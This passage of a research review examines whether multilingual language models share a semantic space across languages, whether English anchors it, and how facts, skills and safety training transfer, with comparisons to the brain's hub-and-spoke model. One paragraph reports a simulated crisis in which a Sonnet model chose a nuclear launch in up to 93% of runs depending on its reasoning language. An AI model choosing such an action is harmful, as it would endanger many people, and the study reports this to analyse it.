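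"Closer" may partly mean that words share characters or letters. To score words with several tokens, Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens:

$$P(\text{word}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

The Chinese and Japanese words in each pair are written differently, but one example pair, 原则 and 原則 ("principle"), has the same first character. If a tokenizer splits these words into characters, $p_1$ is identical for both, and a hidden state that raises the Chinese word's score also raises the Japanese word's. French "principe" and English "principle" raise the same problem. Comparing word pairs with no characters or letters in common would show how much of the effect remains.

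### Models trained without English

Swallow and LLM-jp differ from Llama-2 in more than their language mix, so the cleanest test is to train several models that differ only in that mix. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained four 12-layer models on 90%, 70%, 50% and 20% English, with the rest split equally between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a fifth model on equal parts of those four languages and no English. The models are small, with about 178 million parameters each.

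A *cross-layer transcoder* is a separate network that imitates a model's feed-forward networks using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what the feed-forward networks add to the hidden state, not the hidden state itself. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell \to \ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

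Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward network at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ holds the strengths of the features computed from it, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the imitated output at layer $\ell'$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Researchers can then trace how features influence one another and the answer, and draw these influences as an *attribution graph*.

For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues recorded the languages of the passages that activated it most. They then calculated the entropy of how these languages were distributed, scaled from 0 for a single language to 1 for an even spread. They trained the transcoders on equal samples of each language, so the transcoders themselves shouldn't favour English.

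For all four training mixtures, the average entropy was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Features shared by several languages therefore don't depend on English or on any other dominant language.

Harrasse and colleagues call this an architectural property, but that goes beyond their evidence, because their four-layer models, trained on simple stories, didn't show the rise and fall. A feature can also be active in several languages without meaning the same thing in each. Similarly, Riemenschneider and Frank's model used the same directions for different meanings in two languages.

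Some of the attribution graphs address this second problem. For the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is", most languages activated a group of features related to men and women. In the 90% English model, Arabic didn't activate this group, and the model got the answer wrong. When the researchers added these features to the hidden state, the model gave the correct Arabic word. So the model could use the features to answer in Arabic, even though the Arabic prompt didn't activate them. In the 50% and 20% English models, Arabic did activate the group. This suggests that the data mix affects how well a language connects to shared features, even when the mix doesn't create those features.

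The paper also reports that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew, and concludes that languages converge on English. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet that condition for two languages only if each accounted for exactly half of the passages, so overlaps of 77% or more can't follow from the definition as stated.

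The model without English gives a more reliable result. Training data can determine which language's words lie closest to the shared space, as it seems to do in LLM-jp, even if a dominant language didn't bring the languages together.

### Translations hidden in web text

If sharing doesn't depend on a dominant language, it might come from documents that contain the same content in two languages. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) looked for such documents in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. About 1.4% of the passages contained both English and another language, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. That 0.34% still provided over 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages.

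They then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations. They tested the models on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the passages lowered the score from 12.5 to 5.1 at one billion parameters, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 at eight billion. Larger models thus seem to need translations less, although both sizes learned from the same amount of text, so the larger one may not have been fully trained.

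Languages with more text in PaLM's training data also had more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. So if well-represented languages align better with English, that alone doesn't show whether the cause is the amount of text or the number of translations. Briakou and colleagues counted only translations to or from English, so their figures don't show how often the data contains translations between other languages.

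In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how mixed-language documents affect hidden states. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish, then repeated the training without the roughly 2% of documents that mixed the two languages. Average translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only text that switches between languages raised it to 12.4.

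To measure sharing, they took 3,000 translated sentence pairs and 2,000 word pairs and checked how often an item's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation:

| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, all documents | Words, no mixed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 (last) | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

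Sentences in the middle layers matched almost as well without mixed documents. Word matching declined more, but over half of the words still had the right nearest neighbour at layer 12, compared with 0.05% by chance. Most of the sharing therefore doesn't depend on the removed documents. As in other translation tests, names and numbers may have made the sentences easier to match. The word test is closer to the hypothesis's claim about concepts, and translations in the training data clearly improved its results.

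The filter also let some mixed text through. It kept documents whose language mixture had an entropy below 0.1, which allows up to about 2% of the text to be in a second language. A long English article that quotes and translates one French sentence could therefore stay in the data. The languages also all use the Latin alphabet and share many words, although in experiments on small encoders, shared vocabulary contributed little.

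Mixed documents mattered more for producing the right language. When asked to translate 1,000 English sentences into German, the model trained on all documents wrote German 86.6% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the model trained without mixed documents. Most of the other outputs were in English. When the model trained without mixed documents did write German, its translations were also much worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU compared with 17.4. Shao and colleagues found that these translations often kept the main statement but lost details such as "immediately". A model can therefore match sentences well across languages but lack the precise links between words that translation requires.

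### The share of English or the amount of other text?

If the total amount of training data is fixed, adding English means removing text in other languages. Comparing models trained this way doesn't show whether a change comes from the extra English or from the missing text. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two effects using models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and text in 30 languages.

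In one series of models, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens while the share of English rose. The models predicted text in the other languages about as well as before until English reached roughly 40% of the total, then did worse. In the other series, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text in every model's training data and added English to it. These models predicted the other languages about as well even when English made up 60% of the total. The decline in the first series therefore came mainly from having less text in the other languages.

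This is encouraging for multilingual models, but it doesn't show what happened to the anchor, because Foroutan and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores, not hidden states. A model's middle layers could move closer to English words without its predictions in other languages getting worse. Applying the logit lens to the second series would test the training-data account directly, because only the amount of English changes in that series.

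They also trained some models on only English for the first quarter of training. These models ended up predicting the other languages about as well as models trained on all the languages from the start. So even if early training on English leaves a lasting anchor, as it may have in Swallow, it doesn't necessarily make the model worse at other languages.

### Tokenizer, script and language similarity

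Models trained on different data mixes often have different tokenizers too. The models with more Japanese data have larger vocabularies: Swallow has 43,176 tokens and LLM-jp has 96,867, compared with 32,000 for Llama-2. Llama-2's tokenizer splits some characters, such as 准, into three byte tokens. A word of two such characters takes six tokens, and even if each had a probability of 70%, their product would be only 12%. Zhong and colleagues' method may therefore understate the amount of Chinese or Japanese in Llama-2's middle layers.

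Harrasse and colleagues avoided this problem by using one tokenizer, built from equal amounts of text in the five languages, for all their mixtures. This makes the comparison between mixtures fair, but the tokenizer still suits some languages better than others. It splits Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53, and the Arabic tokens correspond to meaningful parts of words much less often. The model's first few layers have to reassemble these pieces into words. Arabic text still activates the shared features in the middle layers, but often more weakly, so a language can be at a disadvantage even with an equal share of the data.

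Foroutan and colleagues tested language similarity by using either English or Russian as the main language for two groups of languages, one Slavic and one written in Cyrillic. English and Russian worked about equally well when the main language made up no more than half of the text. Above that share, Russian was slightly better, and combining the two was best overall. So a related main language seems to help most when the other languages have little text. The experiment can't separate the effect of related grammar and vocabulary from that of a common alphabet, because the groups share six languages, including Mongolian, which isn't Slavic.

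## Does a shared space make knowledge and skills carry over between languages?

If a model translates through a shared space, the quality of its translations should depend on how well it reads the source language and writes the target language, not on the particular pair. Facts should also carry over, so that a model can use something it learned from German text to answer a question in Korean, provided the question leads to the same representation. So far, these predictions have held up better for translation and general skills than for facts.

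### Predicting translation quality from single languages

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested the prediction about translation on Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. An interlingua is a common intermediate form between languages. The researchers had both models translate between 24 languages in every direction, then approximated the BLEU score for source language $S$ and target language $T$ as

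$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_T$ are adjustments for the two languages. If a model scores 40 from Spanish to French, 30 from Hindi to French and 32 from Spanish to German, the formula implies a score of 22 from Hindi to German. If there were a special link between Spanish and French, the scores would not fit the formula.

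The formula explained 93% of the variance in Llama's scores and 88% in Aya's. With random scores for the 552 directions, it would explain only about 8%. But the adjustments come from the translation scores themselves, so the result doesn't show that ability in single languages produces the pattern. Brinton and colleagues therefore also predicted the scores from separate tests in each language. The table shows the variance explained for 18 languages, first without and then with a term that multiplies the source and target languages' test scores:

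| Test in each language | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| general knowledge (GlobalMMLU) | 73.9% → 74.1% | 51.0% → 51.0% |
| preferring grammatical sentences (MultiBLiMP) | 29.4% → 29.4% | 23.5% → 23.6% |
| predicting text (perplexity per token) | 4.6% → 4.6% | 0.2% → 0.3% |

The extra term adds almost nothing, as the hypothesis predicts. But the test is narrow, because it wouldn't detect a bonus for related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. The best predictor also reflects more than ability in one language. GlobalMMLU is based on an English test, so a model may do well on it in Turkish by using facts it learned in English.

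Training data is a more serious confounder. A model that has seen more text in a language will usually do better on both the tests and the translations, and Brinton and colleagues note that GlobalMMLU scores largely follow how much text a language has. Even a model with separate routes for every pair could produce the same pattern. Suppose the number of translation examples for a pair is proportional to the product of the two languages' shares of the training data, $p_S$ and $p_T$, and quality rises with the logarithm of that number. Then

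$$\text{quality} = a + b\log(p_S\,p_T) = a + b\log p_S + b\log p_T$$

which has no term for the pair. This simple version predicts that source and target matter equally, whereas in Llama the average scores varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages. But BLEU counts matching word sequences, which could exaggerate differences between target languages.

### Attention heads that serve several tasks

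Brinton and colleagues also intervened on attention heads. For all 56 translation directions between eight languages, they measured how much more probable a correct translation was after the matching source sentence than after a different one. They then estimated each head's contribution to this difference with a fast approximation to activation patching. The same heads mattered in almost every direction. In Llama, nine of the ten most important heads ranked among the top 30 in all 56 directions, and the tenth did so in 55.

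One experiment took the ten attention heads that most favoured correct translations and replaced their outputs with their average values. This lowered translation scores (BLEU) about twice as much as doing the same to random heads from the same layers. It also weakened the preference for correct GlobalMMLU answers more than replacing the random heads' outputs did.

The grammar results are less clear. Disabling these heads reduced the preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages, which the paper takes as a sign of reuse. But disabling random heads also reduced it in seven of the eight languages in both models, and by a similar amount on average. The heads that favoured *wrong* translations provide better evidence. Disabling them strengthened the preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages in both models, while disabling random heads slightly weakened it on average.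 Some heads that affect translation therefore also affect tasks in a single language.

### Learning to translate Xhosa from Xhosa text

If translation depends on reading one language and writing another, practice in one of them should help even without translated examples. Brinton and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, on 100 million tokens of either unpaired text, 80% of it in Xhosa, or paired Xhosa and English sentences:

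| Direction and model | Before | Unpaired text | Paired sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English, Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English, TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa, Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa, TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

Training on unpaired text improved translation from Xhosa into English by 99% as much as training on paired sentences did in Llama, and by 73% as much in TinyAya. This is the study's most direct support for the hypothesis, since the unpaired training contained no translation task. But both models could already translate some Xhosa, so the training may have only strengthened existing links between the languages. Translation into Xhosa remained very poor with either kind of text. Similar training on German and Thai did not consistently improve results, perhaps because Llama already knew those languages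 well.

### Facts known in only one language

Answering a factual question from memory is harder than translating, because the model has to find the content in its own parameters instead of in the prompt. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of recall with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

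The transfer score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in the source language that it also answers correctly in another language. It was 67.0% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and between 17% and 40% for four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. In the Qwen 2.5 series, larger models recalled more facts, but transfer improved little beyond 14 billion parameters. These scores may overstate transfer, because a model could have learned some of the facts separately in the second language from sources other than Wikipedia.

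Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. It answered 34.5% of questions correctly in both languages without help, 41.4% when told which language the fact came from, and 47.4% when also given the article's title. The figure rose to 94.3% when the prompt included the relevant passage, still in the source language. So the model could understand a passage in one language and answer in another, but it often couldn't retrieve the fact from memory.

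Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.82% in English to 68.61% when the question and its options were in a random mixture of five European languages. If models compared answers purely by meaning, mixing the languages should matter little. However, part of the problem seems to be a bias against the option that looks different. Models did worst when only the correct option was in another language, and better than on all-English questions when only a wrong option was.

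In a more controlled test, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on English text about invented authors. The models still answered questions about those authors best in English. The researchers report that further training on mixed-language text narrowed such gaps between languages, even when that text covered unrelated subjects.

### How a shared space can fail to deliver a fact

Recalling a fact may require a closer match between hidden states than the usual tests of sharing do. Suppose a neuron stores a fact learned from German text and supplies the answer only if the hidden state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a certain direction. The hidden state for the German question has a similarity of 0.9, the one for its Korean translation 0.7, and the one for an unrelated Korean question 0.1. The translation is much closer than the unrelated question, so the model passes a test of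 sharing, but it can't answer the translated question.

Names are one case where the match fails. In Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer was lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%) and highest from German to Indonesian (100%), which are unrelated but use the same alphabet. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) examined five newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. After controlling for each model's reading comprehension in the language of the question, among other factors, the paper reports that sharing a script with the source language raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points, while belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

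To test whether names caused the gap, the researchers started the model's reasoning with the question's key name in its original language. In Qwen3-235B, this raised accuracy from 26.1% to 28.6% when the scripts differed and left it at 32.7% when they matched. Failing to recognise names therefore explains some of the gap, but more than half remained. Translating unfamiliar names between scripts can also make the questions ambiguous.

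Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled what a model could learn in each language. They further trained a small English model on Persian text after removing the facts they would later ask about. In the strictest version, they removed every sentence that mentioned the person or thing a question was about. Most facts the model knew in English then failed to transfer to Persian, and facts about rare subjects hardly transferred at all. However, this version also kept the model from learning the subject's Persian name from context, so a model that stores facts in a fully shared form could fail for that reason alone.

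Fierro and colleagues concluded from their patching experiments that retrieval itself can also depend on language. In other cases, a model can find the right concept but fail to put it into words in the final layers. None of these failures requires completely separate spaces, but they rule out the strong claim that a model can use a fact learned in one language in every other language.

### Conflicting documents

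Even when the prompt contains the information, the language of the question can affect which answer a model gives. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models an English Wikipedia article together with its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and changed only the language of the question. They chose facts newer than each model's training data so that the models couldn't easily answer from memory.

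When only the non-English article contained the answer, closed models such as GPT-5.5 did about equally well whether the question was in English or the article's language. Three open models with eight billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. The models could use information from either language, but when the English article contained a conflicting version of the fact, they tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question.

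### Skills and safety training

Skills seem to carry over better than facts. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work in which reasoning that needed no factual knowledge transferred almost perfectly. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found a similar division in models for Japanese. Scores on Japanese versions of mathematics and general-knowledge tests rose with total training computation, while scores on questions about Japanese culture followed the computation used on Japanese text. Even skills don't transfer completely. Qwen3-32B scored 95.6% on school mathematics problems in English and 77.6% on the same problems in Japanese.

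Safety training can carry over too. In 2024, Li, Yong and Bach reported in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that training on English examples alone made models less toxic in other languages. In mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The training tended to transfer better when a model was better at matching sentences with their translations, as one would expect if the effect depends on shared representations. Li, Yong and Bach contrast this result with earlier studies that found limited transfer for other safety tasks. Refusing a harmful request may be harder to transfer than avoiding toxic language, because the model first has to understand what the request is for.

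### Does a consistent latent language help?

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested whether models perform better when their latent language stays the same across layers. It put long passages in English, Japanese or Chinese before translation and cultural questions, and used the logit lens to measure how much the latent language changed. Accuracy had no stable relationship with consistency. Some correlations were almost perfect in the expected direction, with accuracy falling as consistency fell, while others were nearly as strong in the opposite direction.

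This is weak evidence that consistency doesn't matter. Each correlation is based on only five points, and some of the accuracies were close to zero. The added passages could also lower accuracy by distracting the model. In Gemma 3, for example, accuracy on English questions fell from 29% to 12% as the English passages got longer, while the consistency score stayed at about 0.02.

### Reasoning written in English or Japanese

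The language in which a model writes its reasoning is a separate matter from its latent language, because the written reasoning becomes input for the model's next steps. The models that Bandarkar and colleagues tested almost always wrote their reasoning in English, although the Qwen3 and GLM models sometimes used Chinese for Chinese questions.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) examined a model trained to reason only in Japanese. The model remained competitive on English tasks but fell short on several Japanese ones. Most of the reasoning problems in its training were in English, which may explain the shortfall even if reasoning in Japanese gives better access to Japanese knowledge.

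The choice can also change a model's decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put Anthropic's Sonnet model in a simulated crisis and told it which language to reason in. It chose a nuclear launch in the following share of runs:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

With the English prompt, only the requested reasoning language changed, so the scenario's translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%. But the instruction to reason in a particular language itself had a large effect. Without it, the launch rate for the English prompt was 40%, close to the rate with Japanese reasoning. The experiment shows that a decision can depend on the language of the written reasoning, but it doesn't show which language the middle layers favour.

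### Does an English anchor carry cultural bias?

An English-leaning space could make a model favour American or British assumptions when it answers in other languages. When Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2 about the Japanese school year, the American answer appeared in its middle layers, which hints at such a bias, but the correct answer replaced it in later layers.

Takase and Honda's results suggest a simpler explanation for weak cultural answers, which is that the models were trained on too little text about the culture. Further training on Japanese text raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on one set of Japanese questions from 30.7% to 58.3%, but such training adds knowledge and may also move the anchor. To separate the two effects, researchers could remove the English-leaning part of the middle-layer hidden states without further training and check whether the answers become less American.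 The idea that the anchor itself causes cultural bias is plausible but not yet established.

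## How well does the brain's hub-and-spoke model fit language models?

Wu and colleagues took the term "semantic hub" from neuroscience, citing a 2007 paper by Patterson, Nestor and Rogers. In that paper's hub-and-spoke model, separate brain regions handle different kinds of information about an object, and another region combines them into a concept. The comparison works best for language models that also process images or sound. It works less well for different languages, because the brain model is about the senses, and people take in French and English words through the same senses.

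### Why a brain might need a hub

The spokes are brain regions that each specialise in one kind of information, such as shape, sound or movement. *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components* gives the example of a steering wheel, whose features include its circular shape, its location inside a vehicle and the action of turning it. The hub joins these features into one concept. Most versions of the theory place the hub in the anterior temporal lobes (the front of the temporal lobes, on both sides of the brain).

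Things of the same kind don't always look alike. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026) point out in *Controlled Semantic Cognition* that a pear is shaped more like a lightbulb than like an orange. Suppose we describe each object by five features: bulb shape, round shape, sweet taste, fruity smell and soft flesh. The pear is (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), the orange (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the lightbulb (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). If we compare only the two shape features, the pear's cosine similarity is 1 to the lightbulb and 0 to the orange. If we compare all five, it is 0.5 to the lightbulb and 0.75 to the orange.

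This calculation needs only a complete list of features, not a hub. But someone who sees a pear across the room gets only its shape, so the brain has to supply its other features. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* gives the example of hearing the word "flute" and being able to picture the instrument and imagine its sound. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes a 2004 computer simulation by Rogers and colleagues, in which a central layer connecting all the kinds of information came to represent concepts independently of any one sense.

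This argument doesn't carry over well to languages. A pear's shape doesn't show that it belongs with oranges, but a model can learn this from Chinese text alone because people write about both as fruit. When researchers trained word vectors separately for each language, the vectors were already arranged in similar ways. Reusing a concept across languages may make a language model more efficient, but the model doesn't need a second language to learn the concept.

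### Evidence from patients, and the alternatives

The main evidence for a hub comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which the anterior temporal lobes on both sides gradually deteriorate. Patients lose concepts as well as words. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga describe patients who can't name an orange and don't know to peel it before eating it. In 1975, Elizabeth Warrington described three patients who probably had this disease. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, they lost specific knowledge before general knowledge, while their memory for events remained intact.

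Brain imaging and magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a small area of the brain, also point to the anterior temporal lobes as the hub. Imaging alone would be weaker evidence because other regions also respond to concepts from several senses, but Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga note that damage to those regions doesn't destroy the concepts. The left and right lobes seem to work as one system. Written words activate the left more and social concepts often activate the right more, but only damage to both has severe effects.

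Researchers still disagree about the hub's exact location. *White matter network underlying semantic processing* reports controversy over which part of the anterior temporal lobe is involved, and *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* discusses proposals to place the hub in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. In a later, graded version of the theory, representations become less tied to any one sense the further they are from the sensory areas and the closer they are to the lower front part of the temporal lobe. *A structural connectivity convergence zone in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes* found that connection patterns from across the temporal lobe converge there. This makes the area well placed to combine information, but doesn't show that it does so.

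Some researchers doubt that the brain has a hub at all. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute as one between a "distributed-only" view and a "distributed plus hub" view. On the first, a concept is just the joint activity of the regions for perception, action and language. Both views accept that these regions matter, and *Concepts, Control, and Context* reports that damage to areas that represent actions particularly affects knowledge of tools. The distributed-only view has to explain why damage in one place can affect knowledge from every sense. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* addresses this by simulating semantic dementia in a network whose designers did not decide in advance where meaning would be stored.

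### Comparing seven architectures

In *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) tested which network architecture learns concepts best. Their networks had three artificial senses. Each network received a concept's features in one sense and had to produce its features in a requested sense, so the three possible inputs and three possible outputs made nine tasks. The seven architectures had the same number of units and connections. They differed in whether they had a hub for all three senses, hubs for pairs of senses or no hub, whether they had one or two processing layers, and whether shortcuts linked the senses to the hub.

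All the networks learned the tasks. The researchers then checked whether the internal representation of each concept reflected its features in all the senses, including those the current task didn't use. The best architecture had a single hub, two layers and a few shortcuts. Hubs for pairs of senses were not an adequate substitute, and they interfered when a network also had a full hub, because the network could solve some tasks without using the full hub.

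The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *How does our brain help us understand and interact with the world* (2021) reports that damaging the best of seven candidate networks in different ways caused problems like those seen after a stroke or in dementia. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga stress that this network was chosen only for how well it learned concepts, not for its resemblance to the brain. That makes the match more impressive, but all seven candidates came from theories about the brain, so some resemblance was built in.

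A transformer, the design behind current language models, has the depth that helped the simulated networks. Like their shortcuts, it also carries information directly from early to late layers, but it passes on everything rather than using a small number of learned connections. However, a transformer has no structural bottleneck that forces every language through the same representation. It could learn a direct link between a French word and its English translation alongside a shared concept, much as the simulated networks bypassed the full hub by using their hubs for pairs of senses. The simulations therefore suggest why a shared space would be useful, but they don't imply that a transformer must develop one.

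### Location, spokes, feedback and control

In the brain, a disease can destroy the hub and leave the visual areas intact. The middle layers of a language model aren't a separate hub in this sense, because they also process grammar, word order and the identity of the language. If a model has a hub, it consists of certain directions in the hidden states, and the same neurons can also contribute to other directions.

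The graded version of the hub-and-spoke model fits language models better, because their representations of different languages also converge gradually over the layers. But these representations separate again before the output. The brain's hub sends information back to the regions it came from, whereas a language model passes it on to later layers, so the early and late layers would have to share the role of the spokes.

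Text in every language goes through the same weights, so languages have no separate spokes. Language-specific neurons are the closest equivalent, but related languages share many of them. The vision encoder of a model like LLaVA is much more like a spoke, since it processes only images.

The brain theory also requires signals to travel in both directions between the hub and the spokes. Reading "kick" activates the motor system, and reading "cinnamon" activates areas for smell. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga describe recordings from electrodes in the right temporal pole, the very front of the temporal lobe, in patients with epilepsy. The patients watched short videos and judged either the actor's sex or the action performed. When they judged the actor's sex, signals travelled from a lower side region to the tip of the temporal pole and back. This supports a hub with several stages and internal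 feedback. However, the study tested only one conceptual distinction, and only with visual input, so it doesn't show how information from different senses converges.

In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model processes a token. The lack of feedback from later layers may hurt performance, since models did better on images when Nikankin, Arad and colleagues copied late hidden states back into earlier layers. Mapping between senses is also often one-way. LLaVA can describe a picture of a flute but can't draw one from its name, whereas Anand and colleagues could give patients that drawing task.

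Finally, a person has to select the part of a concept that suits the task. If the task is to sort objects by shape, the pear does belong with the lightbulb. In the brain, frontal and posterior temporal regions support this selection, and patients with damage there tend to fall back on the strongest association. The simulations also worked best when separate units represented the task and the concept. A language model has no dedicated task region, but patching can change the output language without changing the concept. A task vector from text examples can also make a model perform the same task on an image. Language models therefore seem to separate task from content to some extent, though they represent both in the same hidden states.

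### Does the brain have a dominant language?

The hub-and-spoke model has no counterpart to anchoring. Its hub represents concepts in a form that abstracts away from all the senses, and none of them has special status. The closest idea is a rival proposal, which *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* mentions, that language rather than a hub gives concepts the structure that lets people generalise across them. That would give a special role to language in general, but not to any particular language.

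People who speak two languages are the natural test case. Psychologists have long proposed that beginners understand a foreign word through its translation in their first language and only later link it directly to its meaning. This is closer to the claim that models translate into English than to anchoring.

A brain study could show that two languages share a representation without showing that one of them anchors it. Suppose the word "horse" and its Dutch translation "paard" produce similar activity in the anterior temporal lobe of a Dutch–English speaker. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which language, if either, anchors the concept. To test that, the study would need something like the comparison between Llama and Baichuan. It could recruit people who grew up with Dutch and others who grew up with English, have them name pictures in their weaker language, and look for signs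 of the *sound* of the word in their stronger language before they speak. The sound matters because activity related to meaning would be expected whether or not the stronger language anchors the concept. Even a positive result might only show that the two words compete for selection, as the logit-lens readings of "flower" and "花" could.

### The lesion test

The analogy suggests an experiment that would go beyond the evidence from similarity. Removing a concept from the hub should harm that concept in every data type and leave other concepts alone. Damaging a spoke should harm every concept, but only in one data type. For the concept "dog", this gives the following predictions:

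| Damage | Dogs in text | Dogs in images | Other concepts in text | Other concepts in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" in the hub | worse | worse | same | same |
| image spoke | same | worse | same | worse |
| all middle layers | worse | worse | worse | worse |

The last row shows why removing whole layers is a poor test for a shared hub. Every input has to pass through the middle layers, so removing them would harm every data type even if each type used its own directions there. The second row simplifies the brain theory, in which spokes also store knowledge. Damage to visual areas could therefore weaken a person's knowledge of what dogs look like, even when they are reading about dogs.

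If researchers erase the "dog" direction and the model can no longer write "dog", they may have removed only the word. It would be better to ask whether the animal in a picture barks, because the model can answer "yes" or "no" without writing "dog". Researchers should also find the direction using only one data type, such as English text, and then test its removal on Chinese text and images.

A less targeted version would follow semantic dementia more closely. Suppose a damaged model recognises 60% of concepts from pictures and 60% from words. It will fail on both for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of concepts if the two kinds of knowledge fail independently, and for 40% if both depend entirely on one damaged hub. Rare concepts may fail in both forms because they are harder, so the comparison should include concepts of similar difficulty and a model with random damage. If the damage resembles dementia,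 the model should also confuse a zebra with a horse before it confuses it with a car.

Several removal experiments in language models cover parts of this test. Wu and colleagues added or replaced representations but didn't remove any. When Tang and colleagues switched off language-specific neurons, the effect was roughly what damage to a spoke would cause. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues switched off "Russian" neurons in the middle layers, English suffered too, so those neurons behaved more like part of a hub. However, random removals in those layers also did harm. Both studies selected neurons by language, so they don't show what happens when a model loses one concept. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* comes closer, because it targets neurons for particular concepts.

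### A hub or a global workspace?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, compares language models with a different theory of the brain, global workspace theory. According to this theory, most brain processes run separately and without awareness, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and the person can report it. A semantic hub stores general knowledge, such as what a person knows about dogs, whereas the workspace contains what the person is thinking about now.

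The Jacobian lens finds directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Combinations of a few such directions make up the "J-space", which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states. Its contents are meaningful from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers.

One of their examples is directly relevant to anchoring. They asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped these English directions for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This is evidence that a model more recent than Llama-3 can use an English-readable representation to produce a Chinese word. But it is a single example, and the directions for "big" and 大 may overlap. If they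 do, the swap would also have changed the Chinese word directly.

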